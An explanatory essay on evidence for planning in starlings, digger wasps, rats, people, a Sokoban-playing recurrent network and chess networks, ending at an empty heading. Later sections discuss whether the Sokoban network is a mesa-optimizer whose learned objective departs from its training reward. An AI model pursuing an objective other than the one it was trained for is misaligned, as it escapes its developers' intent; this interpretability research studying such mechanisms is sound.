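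Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, suggest that behaviour that looks irrational in a simple experiment may come from rules that suit a more complicated world. For example, if long trips tend to follow long trips in the wild, a starling's latest trip helps predict how long the next will be. Researchers could check this by timing the trips of wild starlings. Without such checks, it could easily become another explanation invented after a model fails.

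### The wasp and the cricket

Digger wasps also feature in a famous story about insect stupidity. A female *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. One experimenter supposedly did this 40 times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, retold the story repeatedly, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

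Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket 40 times, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result with a *Sphex ichneumoneus* female, who stopped inspecting after four moves on two days and after seven on another. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer whose 1963 book brought the story to cognitive scientists, left out these exceptions, although a likely source for the book mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

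In the most systematic version of this experiment, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 female *Sphex ichneumoneus* wasps, moving each wasp's prey up to 15 times. Twelve repeated the visit to the burrow every time, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. A storyteller could therefore use the same kind of behaviour in the same species to illustrate either rigidity or flexibility, depending on which wasp they chose.

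Neither result settles whether the wasp compares alternatives. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards without repositioning it first. Walter Teschner found that in another kind of digger wasp, some females use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, which they must do before they can grasp the prey. A wasp that understood this might also repeat the visit. A wasp that stops inspecting after a few trials may have realized that the inspection is pointless, or her tendency to inspect may weaken each time she does it.

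Other experiments show that digger wasps can use information from earlier in the day. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once and inspects each one before bringing it more caterpillars. They replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much food they brought according to what they had found during the inspection, and sometimes continued to do so into the following day. This takes memory, but a wasp could do it by following a rule such as "bring more if few are left", without comparing possible deliveries.

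The best candidate for problem-solving is a wasp that Teschner numbered 91. Her nest was on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away while she was turning round to grasp it. On the seventh attempt she took hold of the caterpillar by the middle, pulled it above the entrance, and held it back with her legs as she turned. She may have foreseen that this would work, or she may have varied her movements until one worked. To find out, researchers would have to give many wasps the same unfamiliar obstacle and record whether their early failures were random variations or steps towards a method they then used without hesitation.

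## Habits and goal-directed action in rats and people

An animal *plans* when it forms possible courses of action and evaluates their predicted consequences. One resourceful wasp cannot show whether an animal does this. Psychologists have studied the question for decades, mostly with rats and levers. A rat trained to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food, or only because pressing has brought food before. To find out which, psychologists use revaluation tests, in which they change how much the rat values the food while the rat is away from the lever.

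### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar or grain pellets and gave them the other type for free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one type of pellet, until the rats refused it. For the experimental group this was the type they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free type. When the lever returned, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

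Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The experiment included a control group because illness alone might make rats press less. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing came from which food the lever had produced.

The argument depends on the lever delivering nothing during the main test. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from the early twentieth century, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) explains that a rat with only such a link keeps no record of what it is pressing for, so a new aversion to the food cannot by itself change its behaviour. But if pressing produced the food it now disliked, the unpleasant experience would weaken the link, and this rat would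 soon stop too. Without food, the rats could only use what they had learned in training.

In 1985, Dickinson proposed that rats have two systems for controlling behaviour. One is goal-directed and combines a belief that pressing a lever causes food with a desire for the food. The other forms habits of the kind Thorndike described.

### Which training produces habits?

Earlier devaluation experiments on lever-pressing had all failed to show an effect. Perez and Dickinson point out that those experiments used interval schedules, on which food becomes available after some time and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food. In 1983, Dickinson and other colleagues compared the two schedules while matching either the chance of food per press or the rate at which food arrived. Either way, devaluation reduced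 pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

Perez and Dickinson think this is because rats learn what an action does from how closely the rate of reward tracks the rate of the action. Pressing twice as fast on a ratio schedule brings twice as much food, but on an interval schedule, past a certain rate, pressing faster brings hardly any more.

The amount of training also matters. Adams reported in 1982 that rats became insensitive to devaluation after extended training, even on ratio schedules, and kept pressing for food they would not eat. Several laboratories have replicated this, but others have not. In one experiment, rats on an interval schedule remained sensitive throughout 20 sessions. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol if they had been allowed to drink it beforehand, both after 50 training sessions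 and after at least 100. Rats can even become sensitive with more training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation had a significant effect after 16 sessions but not after two or eight.

The habit and goal-directed systems may also both contribute to the same lever press. In the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation, but they still pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats, as we would expect if devaluation removed the goal-directed contribution and left a habit.

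### Model-based and model-free learning

Researchers now often describe the two systems in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α sets how fast it learns. A *model-based* learner stores a *world model*, information that predicts what follows from each action in each state, and uses it to work out the value of an action when it has to choose.

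Suppose every press produces a pellet worth 1, and α is 0.1. After long training, the model-free rat's stored value for pressing is close to 1. Illness then lowers the worth of a pellet to −1. The model-based rat predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, which is now worth −1, so it doesn't press. The model-free rat's stored value is still close to 1, so it presses.

If the test delivered pellets, the model-free rat's stored value would fall to 0.8 after one press and below zero after seven, and over a whole session the rat might behave much like the planner. With no pellets, the reward is 0 and the stored value falls to 0.35 after ten presses. But it falls equally in the control group, so model-free rats in the two groups would behave the same.

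Devaluation therefore tests whether an animal uses a prediction of the outcome, which differs from whether it compares alternatives. A model-free rat with two levers could compare their stored values and press the better one without predicting what either would produce. A rat with only one lever could pass the test without comparing alternatives, by pressing more eagerly the more it wants the food it expects.

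Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a planner with an outdated value for the food would keep pressing the lever. Adams and Dickinson's rats refused to eat the pellets, which suggests that their value for the food was up to date.

### The trouble with producing habits in people

A 2009 experiment appeared to show that people, like rats, become insensitive to devaluation after extended training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally, including two attempts to replicate that result. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition again failed to make people's responses more habitual by the devaluation measure. It did make the responses feel more automatic, and this feeling was related to how often people wrongly responded out of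 habit. Perhaps a measurable change takes weeks or months of practice, far longer than most experiments last.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that a different test, which might have been more sensitive, did not reveal the expected habits either. In this test, called *contingency degradation*, the researcher leaves the reward's value alone and changes the effect of the action, so that responding now prevents the reward. Someone acting out of habit should keep responding anyway.

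In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still enjoy another has a good reason to keep pressing the button for crisps. Researchers need to know how much a person still wants the outcome before concluding that the person has a habit.

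These results leave it uncertain whether laboratory training creates habits in people. But they don't establish that people plan instead, because simple habits are only one alternative to planning.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the value of an outcome once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which values keep changing, so that every choice provides some evidence about how a person is choosing. A player first picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to one screen, which we can call pink, on 70% of trials and to another, blue, on the other 30%. For B, these percentages are reversed. On either screen the player makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

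The revealing trials are those where a player picks A, lands on blue by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A ended in a reward. A planner becomes less likely to, because B is the better way to reach blue. To put in some numbers, suppose the player had valued both screens at 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.7. The values of the two symbols are now

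A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

so the planner should switch to B.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each. On average, people were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be. But the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based planner. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

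Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. A signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner might train the model-free system, which could then carry out the planned choices without further planning. If so, some behaviour that reflects a world model would come from comparisons the brain made earlier.

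### Imitating a planner

A player's winnings are almost no help in identifying a planner. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated the original task with each strategy tuned to win as often as possible. The model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice.

Animals may not plan for so little benefit, so researchers who wanted to use the task with them had reason to increase that benefit. Akam and colleagues examined a simplified version with 80% common transitions and only one option on each screen. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%. But the simplified task also made the strategies harder to tell apart by the usual analysis, which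 measures how one trial affects the next choice.

The simple model-free learner now produced the planner's pattern, although it ignored transitions. When it strongly prefers a symbol, it is more likely to be right, and when it is right, its wins tend to follow common transitions and its losses rare ones. It then repeats its choice because of its existing preference, but the analysis attributes the repetition to the combination of transition and outcome. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

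That correction does not help against a player who follows a fixed rule. This player chooses A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. The table shows what each strategy does after choosing A.

| Screen reached | Result | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common) | Win | A more likely | A more likely | A |
| Pink (common) | Loss | A less likely | A less likely | B |
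| Blue (rare) | Win | A more likely | A less likely | B |
| Blue (rare) | Loss | A less likely | A more likely | A |

The rule matches the planner in every row, but it is a lookup table with four entries. A model-free learner can acquire it by treating the last trial's result as a cue. The rule also wins more often than ordinary model-free learning in the simplified task. It depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials, so an analysis that includes those trials can distinguish the two.

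A more sophisticated strategy avoids this weakness. The player assumes that one screen is currently good and the other bad, updates the probability of each possibility after every trial, and usually picks the symbol that suits the more likely one. This player never predicts where a symbol will lead, yet in the simplified task it won about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two players apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas Daw and colleagues had about 200 trials per person.

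Akam and colleagues do not think these strategies explain most of the human results, because the experimenters had told people how the task worked and gave them little time to discover such regularities. The concern is greater for animals that train for much longer and for people with extensive practice. A demanding second task normally interferes with apparent planning, but after enough practice it no longer does, perhaps because people have replaced planning with a rule. Conversely, a planner that chooses whole sequences of actions in advance may look model-free.

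One remedy, described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, is to occasionally swap the common and rare transitions, which changes where each symbol usually leads. After a swap, the rule "a win on pink means choose A" no longer works, while a planner that keeps learning the transitions can adjust. This excludes the simpler rules, but a more complicated one could still work by tracking which screen is good and which symbol leads there, and storing a response for each combination.

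### A stored forecast

A learner can also store part of the planner's calculation. The *successor representation* is a forecast of how often the learner will visit each state, starting from a given state and behaving as usual. It normally gives less weight to visits further in the future, but we can ignore that here. If M(s, j) is the expected number of visits to state j from state s, and R(j) is the reward in state j, then

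value of s = M(s, 1)·R(1) + M(s, 2)·R(2) + …

In an example building, room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which contains £10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which contains £1. The forecast from room 1 includes one visit to room 5 and none to room 6, so room 1 is worth 1 × £10 + 0 × £1 = £10. Room 2 is worth £1.

Someone then swaps the money. The learner discovers this by starting from rooms 3 and 4, without going back to rooms 1 and 2, and updates R(5) to 1 and R(6) to 10. With these rewards, the old forecast gives the correct values, 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 for room 1 and 10 for room 2.

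Suppose instead that the money stays where it was but the corridors change, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. After starting from rooms 3 and 4 again, the learner corrects its forecasts for those two rooms. Its forecast for room 1 still includes a visit to room 5, because the learner has not started from room 1 since the change. It therefore still values room 1 at £10, although room 1 now leads to £1. A planner would combine the step from room 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6 and value room 1 correctly.

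| Learner | Values of rooms 1 and 2 at first | After the money moves | After the corridors change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Planner | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes such forecasts as stored answers to certain queries, which take little computation to use but are accurate only for those queries. Outcome devaluation changes only the reward, so a rat with a stored forecast would pass the test. When a single step separates the press from the pellet, the forecast and a planner's world model contain the same information. The original two-step task cannot distinguish a stored forecast from planning either, because its transition probabilities never change.

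*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tested whether people plan or rely on a stored forecast of what follows each starting point. People learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Either the rewards or the final pictures were then swapped, and people saw only the later parts of the sequences before saying which starting picture they now preferred. Among the 58 people included in the analysis, preferences shifted more when the rewards were swapped than when the final pictures were. Swapping the final pictures still shifted preferences much more than a control condition in which nothing changed. People who only planned should have adjusted equally well to both swaps, while people who relied only on a stored forecast should not have adjusted to the swapped pictures at all. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture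 of the two.

A second experiment tested whether these people might instead be planners who learned new sequences more slowly than new rewards. Players chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, the connections between rooms stayed the same, but a large new reward made it worthwhile to take a different turn from one of the middle rooms. Players only had to learn about the reward, but a forecast based on their old choices would still mislead them. They changed their first move less often than after an ordinary change of rewards and about as often as after a change of connections, which slow learning of connections cannot explain.

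Even a learner that adjusted perfectly to new connections might not be planning when it chose. It could have replayed remembered steps during a pause before the choice and corrected its forecasts then. But in the picture experiment, people took longest to answer after the sequences had changed, which suggests that they worked out at least part of the answer while choosing.

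## A Sokoban-playing network that plans

Researchers can read every number that a neural network computes and change any of them to see what difference it makes, whereas psychologists can only infer what happens when a person pauses before choosing. One small network that researchers have studied in particular detail plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the level unsolvable.

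Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it by reward alone. At each step, the network receives a picture of the level, gives a probability for each possible move, and estimates how much reward is still to come. It earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses a small amount for every step. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than the network had estimated. Researchers call this training model-free because nobody gives the network a model of the game or a search procedure, but the network could still develop its own world model and use it to plan.

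The design is a *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC, whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the version researchers have studied most, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates these numbers mainly from the numbers on that square and the squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. All three layers run three times for each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation it began on an earlier move.

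### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by how a network behaves. They asked whether a definition should deny that a network plans because of how it works inside, even if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited experience and make good use of extra time.

The DRC solved 99% of ordinary levels it hadn't seen before. Although it trained only on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 34% for an earlier network that had a built-in way of simulating future moves. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the DRC did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version of the network did 33.5 points worse.

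To test the effect of extra time, researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It received no new information during those steps, but its performance on a set of harder levels rose by about 5%. A lookup table that matched each picture to a move would not have improved, because it would return the same move each time it was given the same picture.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that giving it six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it could solve only with these extra steps, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. They also found that early in a level, the network sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step.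 Forcing it to stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced much of the circling.

But extra time could help without any planning. FAR AI, the organization behind the replication, called the network a mesa-optimizer in a post titled *Pacing outside the box*. One reader asked whether the network might just be using the extra time to extract more complex features from the picture, as a network with more layers would, and pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search.

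### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also thought the behavioural evidence was insufficient, because complicated heuristics might produce the same behaviour. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. They trained another DRC and looked inside it for each of these three processes.

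The researchers began with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from where. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, and it had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to work out the answer itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the network's activity. Across the whole board, the predictions made from the network's activity usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

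Predicting an agent's future from its internal activity does not show that the agent plans. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the position of other model-free agents 50 to 100 steps ahead at better than chance, and presents this as evidence that they can plan. But those agents often returned to the middle of their arena, which would make their future positions partly predictable even without planning.

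Bush and colleagues therefore tracked how the predicted routes changed over time. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks of computation, the routes matched its later moves more closely. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced a direct one that was blocked.

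Finally, the researchers tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Each probe had learned a pattern of activity for each answer it could give. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long way in 98.8% of the first set of levels and push the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the box interventions succeeded in 56.2% of levels.

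These levels were simple. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on much harder levels with a more precise method and redirected boxes in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any alternative direction worked without getting the box stuck. The network apparently still avoids some bad pushes after researchers edit its plan.

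The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker than the evidence that it forms and follows them. A route might improve over time because the network rates it and revises it when the rating is low, or because each tick corrects some errors. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number inside the network that represented the value of each plan and did not find one. The benefit of extra time also did not correspond to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value.

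Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether teams of AI agents could reproduce Bush and colleagues' findings. They gave the teams a trained network and asked whether it forms plans, but withheld the original results and web access. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best with probes and less well with interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. This supports the individual findings more than their interpretation, because Chung worked on both studies and the score measured agreement with the original paper.

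### How a path grows

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the algorithm used by the network from the 2024 study through its weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels represent future moves, and named these *path channels*. Most represent a single direction. If a "box down" channel is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will move down. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others the following 40, so the network can store plans for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

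The network extends paths using *kernels*, the small grids of weights that determine how activity on one square affects its neighbours. The picture of the level first activates short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent. If "box down" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the square below, where the box would arrive. A backward kernel extends paths from the targets in the opposite direction. Weaker kernels add turns. A path stops growing when it meets a wall or reaches its destination.

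The same kernels also remove paths. A wall can produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path that led to it. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went straight at a fork, turned, and hit a wall. The negative activity weakened it back to the fork, where the other branch then grew and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and ran it through the wall. They repeated this intervention at similar moments in 512 levels. It prevented the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where other mechanisms also remove paths.

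One of those mechanisms is competition. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until one remains. We can imitate this with a simple rule and some invented numbers. Let "down" start at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and at each tick let

new strength = old strength + 0.5 × (old strength − rival's strength)

with strengths kept between 0 and 1. After one tick the strengths are 0.65 and 0.45, after two they are 0.75 and 0.35, and after four they are 1 and 0. If a dead end had first lowered "down" to 0.3, "right" would have won after three ticks. In the real network, the researchers removed the kernels through which two directions compete, and both paths stayed active.

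Several tests support this account. To test which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased the path channels' memory of earlier steps but left them able to respond to recent pictures. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the greater number of path channels does not explain the difference.

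Editing the channels for box and agent movement also redirected the agent in 88.1% of attempts, counting an attempt as successful if it got the agent to make any of the alternative moves. This success rate was higher than with the probes, probably because the probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan. The edits tested control over the next move, so the memory test is better evidence that the channels carry long plans.

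The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network solved the level with the fork on a 20 × 20 grid, but not on a 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 grid, because the activity faded as paths grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, it solved the 40 × 40 version. They also had to replace its output stage with a simpler one, because the original only fits 10 × 10 levels. Paths still faded in much larger levels, and multiplying the kernels by 1.4 could make the activity chaotic. A conventional search program would not have this problem, because the paths it stores do not weaken with length.

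### Does the network have an objective?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the 2026 revision of this work, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. Hubinger and colleagues had discussed such optimizers only as a possibility. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the kernels act as a model of where each move leads, and that the strength of a path acts as its value. In 2024, much the same group doubted that the network searched at all. They had been looking for a number that rated a whole plan, and they now find the rating spread along the path.

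But this rating does not match the reward used in training. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but a path's activity does not weaken with length to reflect this. The network usually picks short paths because they connect first. If a path grows by one square from each end per tick, a path of 7 squares connects after 4 ticks. A path of 13 squares would need 7 ticks, and by then the shorter path has suppressed it.

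The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly built paths in its memory, with total lengths of 13 and 7. When each path needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one, because it arrived in a straight line and so had stronger activity. The six extra pushes would lower the score by at least 0.6 points. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path.

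This process could be a search even if it is a race between local reactions, because some conventional search algorithms also work like a race. Breadth-first search examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The first path it finds is the shortest, although it never compares the lengths of two complete paths. Each square of the network responds mainly to its neighbours, but this doesn't rule out search either, since every computation consists of small steps. The process is a search if those steps together produce alternatives and select among them.

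*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR AI project, describes a network that spreads positive activity from the start and goal of a maze and negative activity from its dead ends. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer, with a very limited range of goals. Each maze has only one path between any two places, so the network can eliminate every wrong turn without having to choose between two good paths. The Sokoban network does have to choose. In the level with two equally good routes, the researchers could see both candidates and remove the mechanism that chose between them.

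The Sokoban network meets the loose definition of an internal optimizer because it generates alternatives while it operates and selects among them by how strongly and how soon they connect a box to a target. This goes beyond chemotaxis, in which a bacterium never represents two possible routes at once. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network also meets this definition, at least when the plans are routes for one box.

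Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The targets are explicitly represented, and positive activity begins at them. The preference for short paths is not represented in path strength and exists only in how fast paths grow. According to the slides, the researchers identified "sort of a value function", which seems a fair description.

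It is also unclear whether the network has a different objective from the one in training or pursues the same one imperfectly. A driver who takes the first workable route may still want the shortest. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network's separate estimate of future reward probably depends on how many squares its paths occupy, so the network has information about length even though it does not use it to choose between routes. In ordinary levels the two interpretations predict nearly the same behaviour, and the researchers had to plant unfinished paths to expose the mismatch. The network is therefore at most a mild example of what Hubinger and colleagues feared.

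The larger gap in the evidence is that Taufeeque and colleagues have found a mechanism that selects among routes, but not one that compares complete solutions to a level. A solution has to move four boxes without letting one block another, but the network plans for each box separately, and they do not know what determines when it switches between boxes. Small changes that seem irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network selects, and not always for the better.

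It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other networks. Four more DRCs with different random starting weights developed path channels and similar kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. But a DRC suits this algorithm unusually well, because its memory has the same layout as the board and activity spreads across it one square at a time. Networks with other designs may have to look ahead differently, as a chess-playing network appears to do.

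## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes overrides what it finds

A program can play some chess positions perfectly without looking ahead. An *endgame tablebase* records, for every position with a given small number of pieces, who wins if both sides play their best. A computer fills in the table backwards from all possible checkmates, finding first the positions where a player can give mate at once, then the positions where the opponent cannot prevent that, and so on. Positions it never reaches are draws. Complete tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces. *Op1*, a post from the online chess site Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece table that takes up 63 tebibytes and covers about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in games.

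A program picks a move by looking up the result stored in a table for each position it could move to, then choosing the move with the best result. This is a trivial comparison of alternatives. If the table stored the best move for each position instead, the program would play just as well without comparing anything.

No table could hold every position in chess, so conventional chess programs (*engines*) such as Stockfish search during the game. An engine that searches deeply enough will also play a seven-piece ending perfectly, and no one could tell from its results whether it was searching or using a table.

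### Strong play without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to play chess well with all the searching done before the game. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 analyse each legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. The largest version had 270 million parameters. In a game, the network scores every legal move, and a simple program plays the highest-scoring one without working out how the opponent might reply.

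In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%.) Against other programs on the site, its rating was 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

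The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it was not just recalling positions. But its rating is compatible with both a vast collection of heuristics and a search run within its layers. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network of the same size. That network made legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and adapted somewhat to Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, but it played worse than programs that search. These results do not settle the matter either, because heuristics about how pieces attack and defend would also carry over to shuffled positions.

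Bad play can be misleading too. The network from Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to finish games it was winning easily, because it switched between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues had counted every forced mate in the training data as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network wasn't trained to prefer faster wins. Its failure to finish these games therefore doesn't necessarily show that it couldn't plan.

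### Reading a future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. Even without search, its rating on Lichess is above 2600. Like the Sokoban network, it keeps separate numbers for each square, but its *attention heads* can move information directly between any two squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information passes from one square to the other.

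The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move, the rook's, while choosing the first.

To test this, they used *activation patching*. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected this network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They ran the network on both positions and copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. If the winning move then becomes much less likely, the choice depended on information held at that square. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends was equivalent, on average,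 to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role, the average effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to only 37%. Patching the square where the opponent's reply ends did not have a similar effect, and the researchers are unsure why.

The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Of the head's 4,096 attention weights, one links those two squares. Setting it to zero lowered the winning move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the effect was at least that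 large in 60% of the puzzles tested.

Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This shows that the network contains information about that move, while the evidence that it uses the information comes from the interventions. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favoured look-ahead and followed only the best line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

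### Winning moves that the network discards

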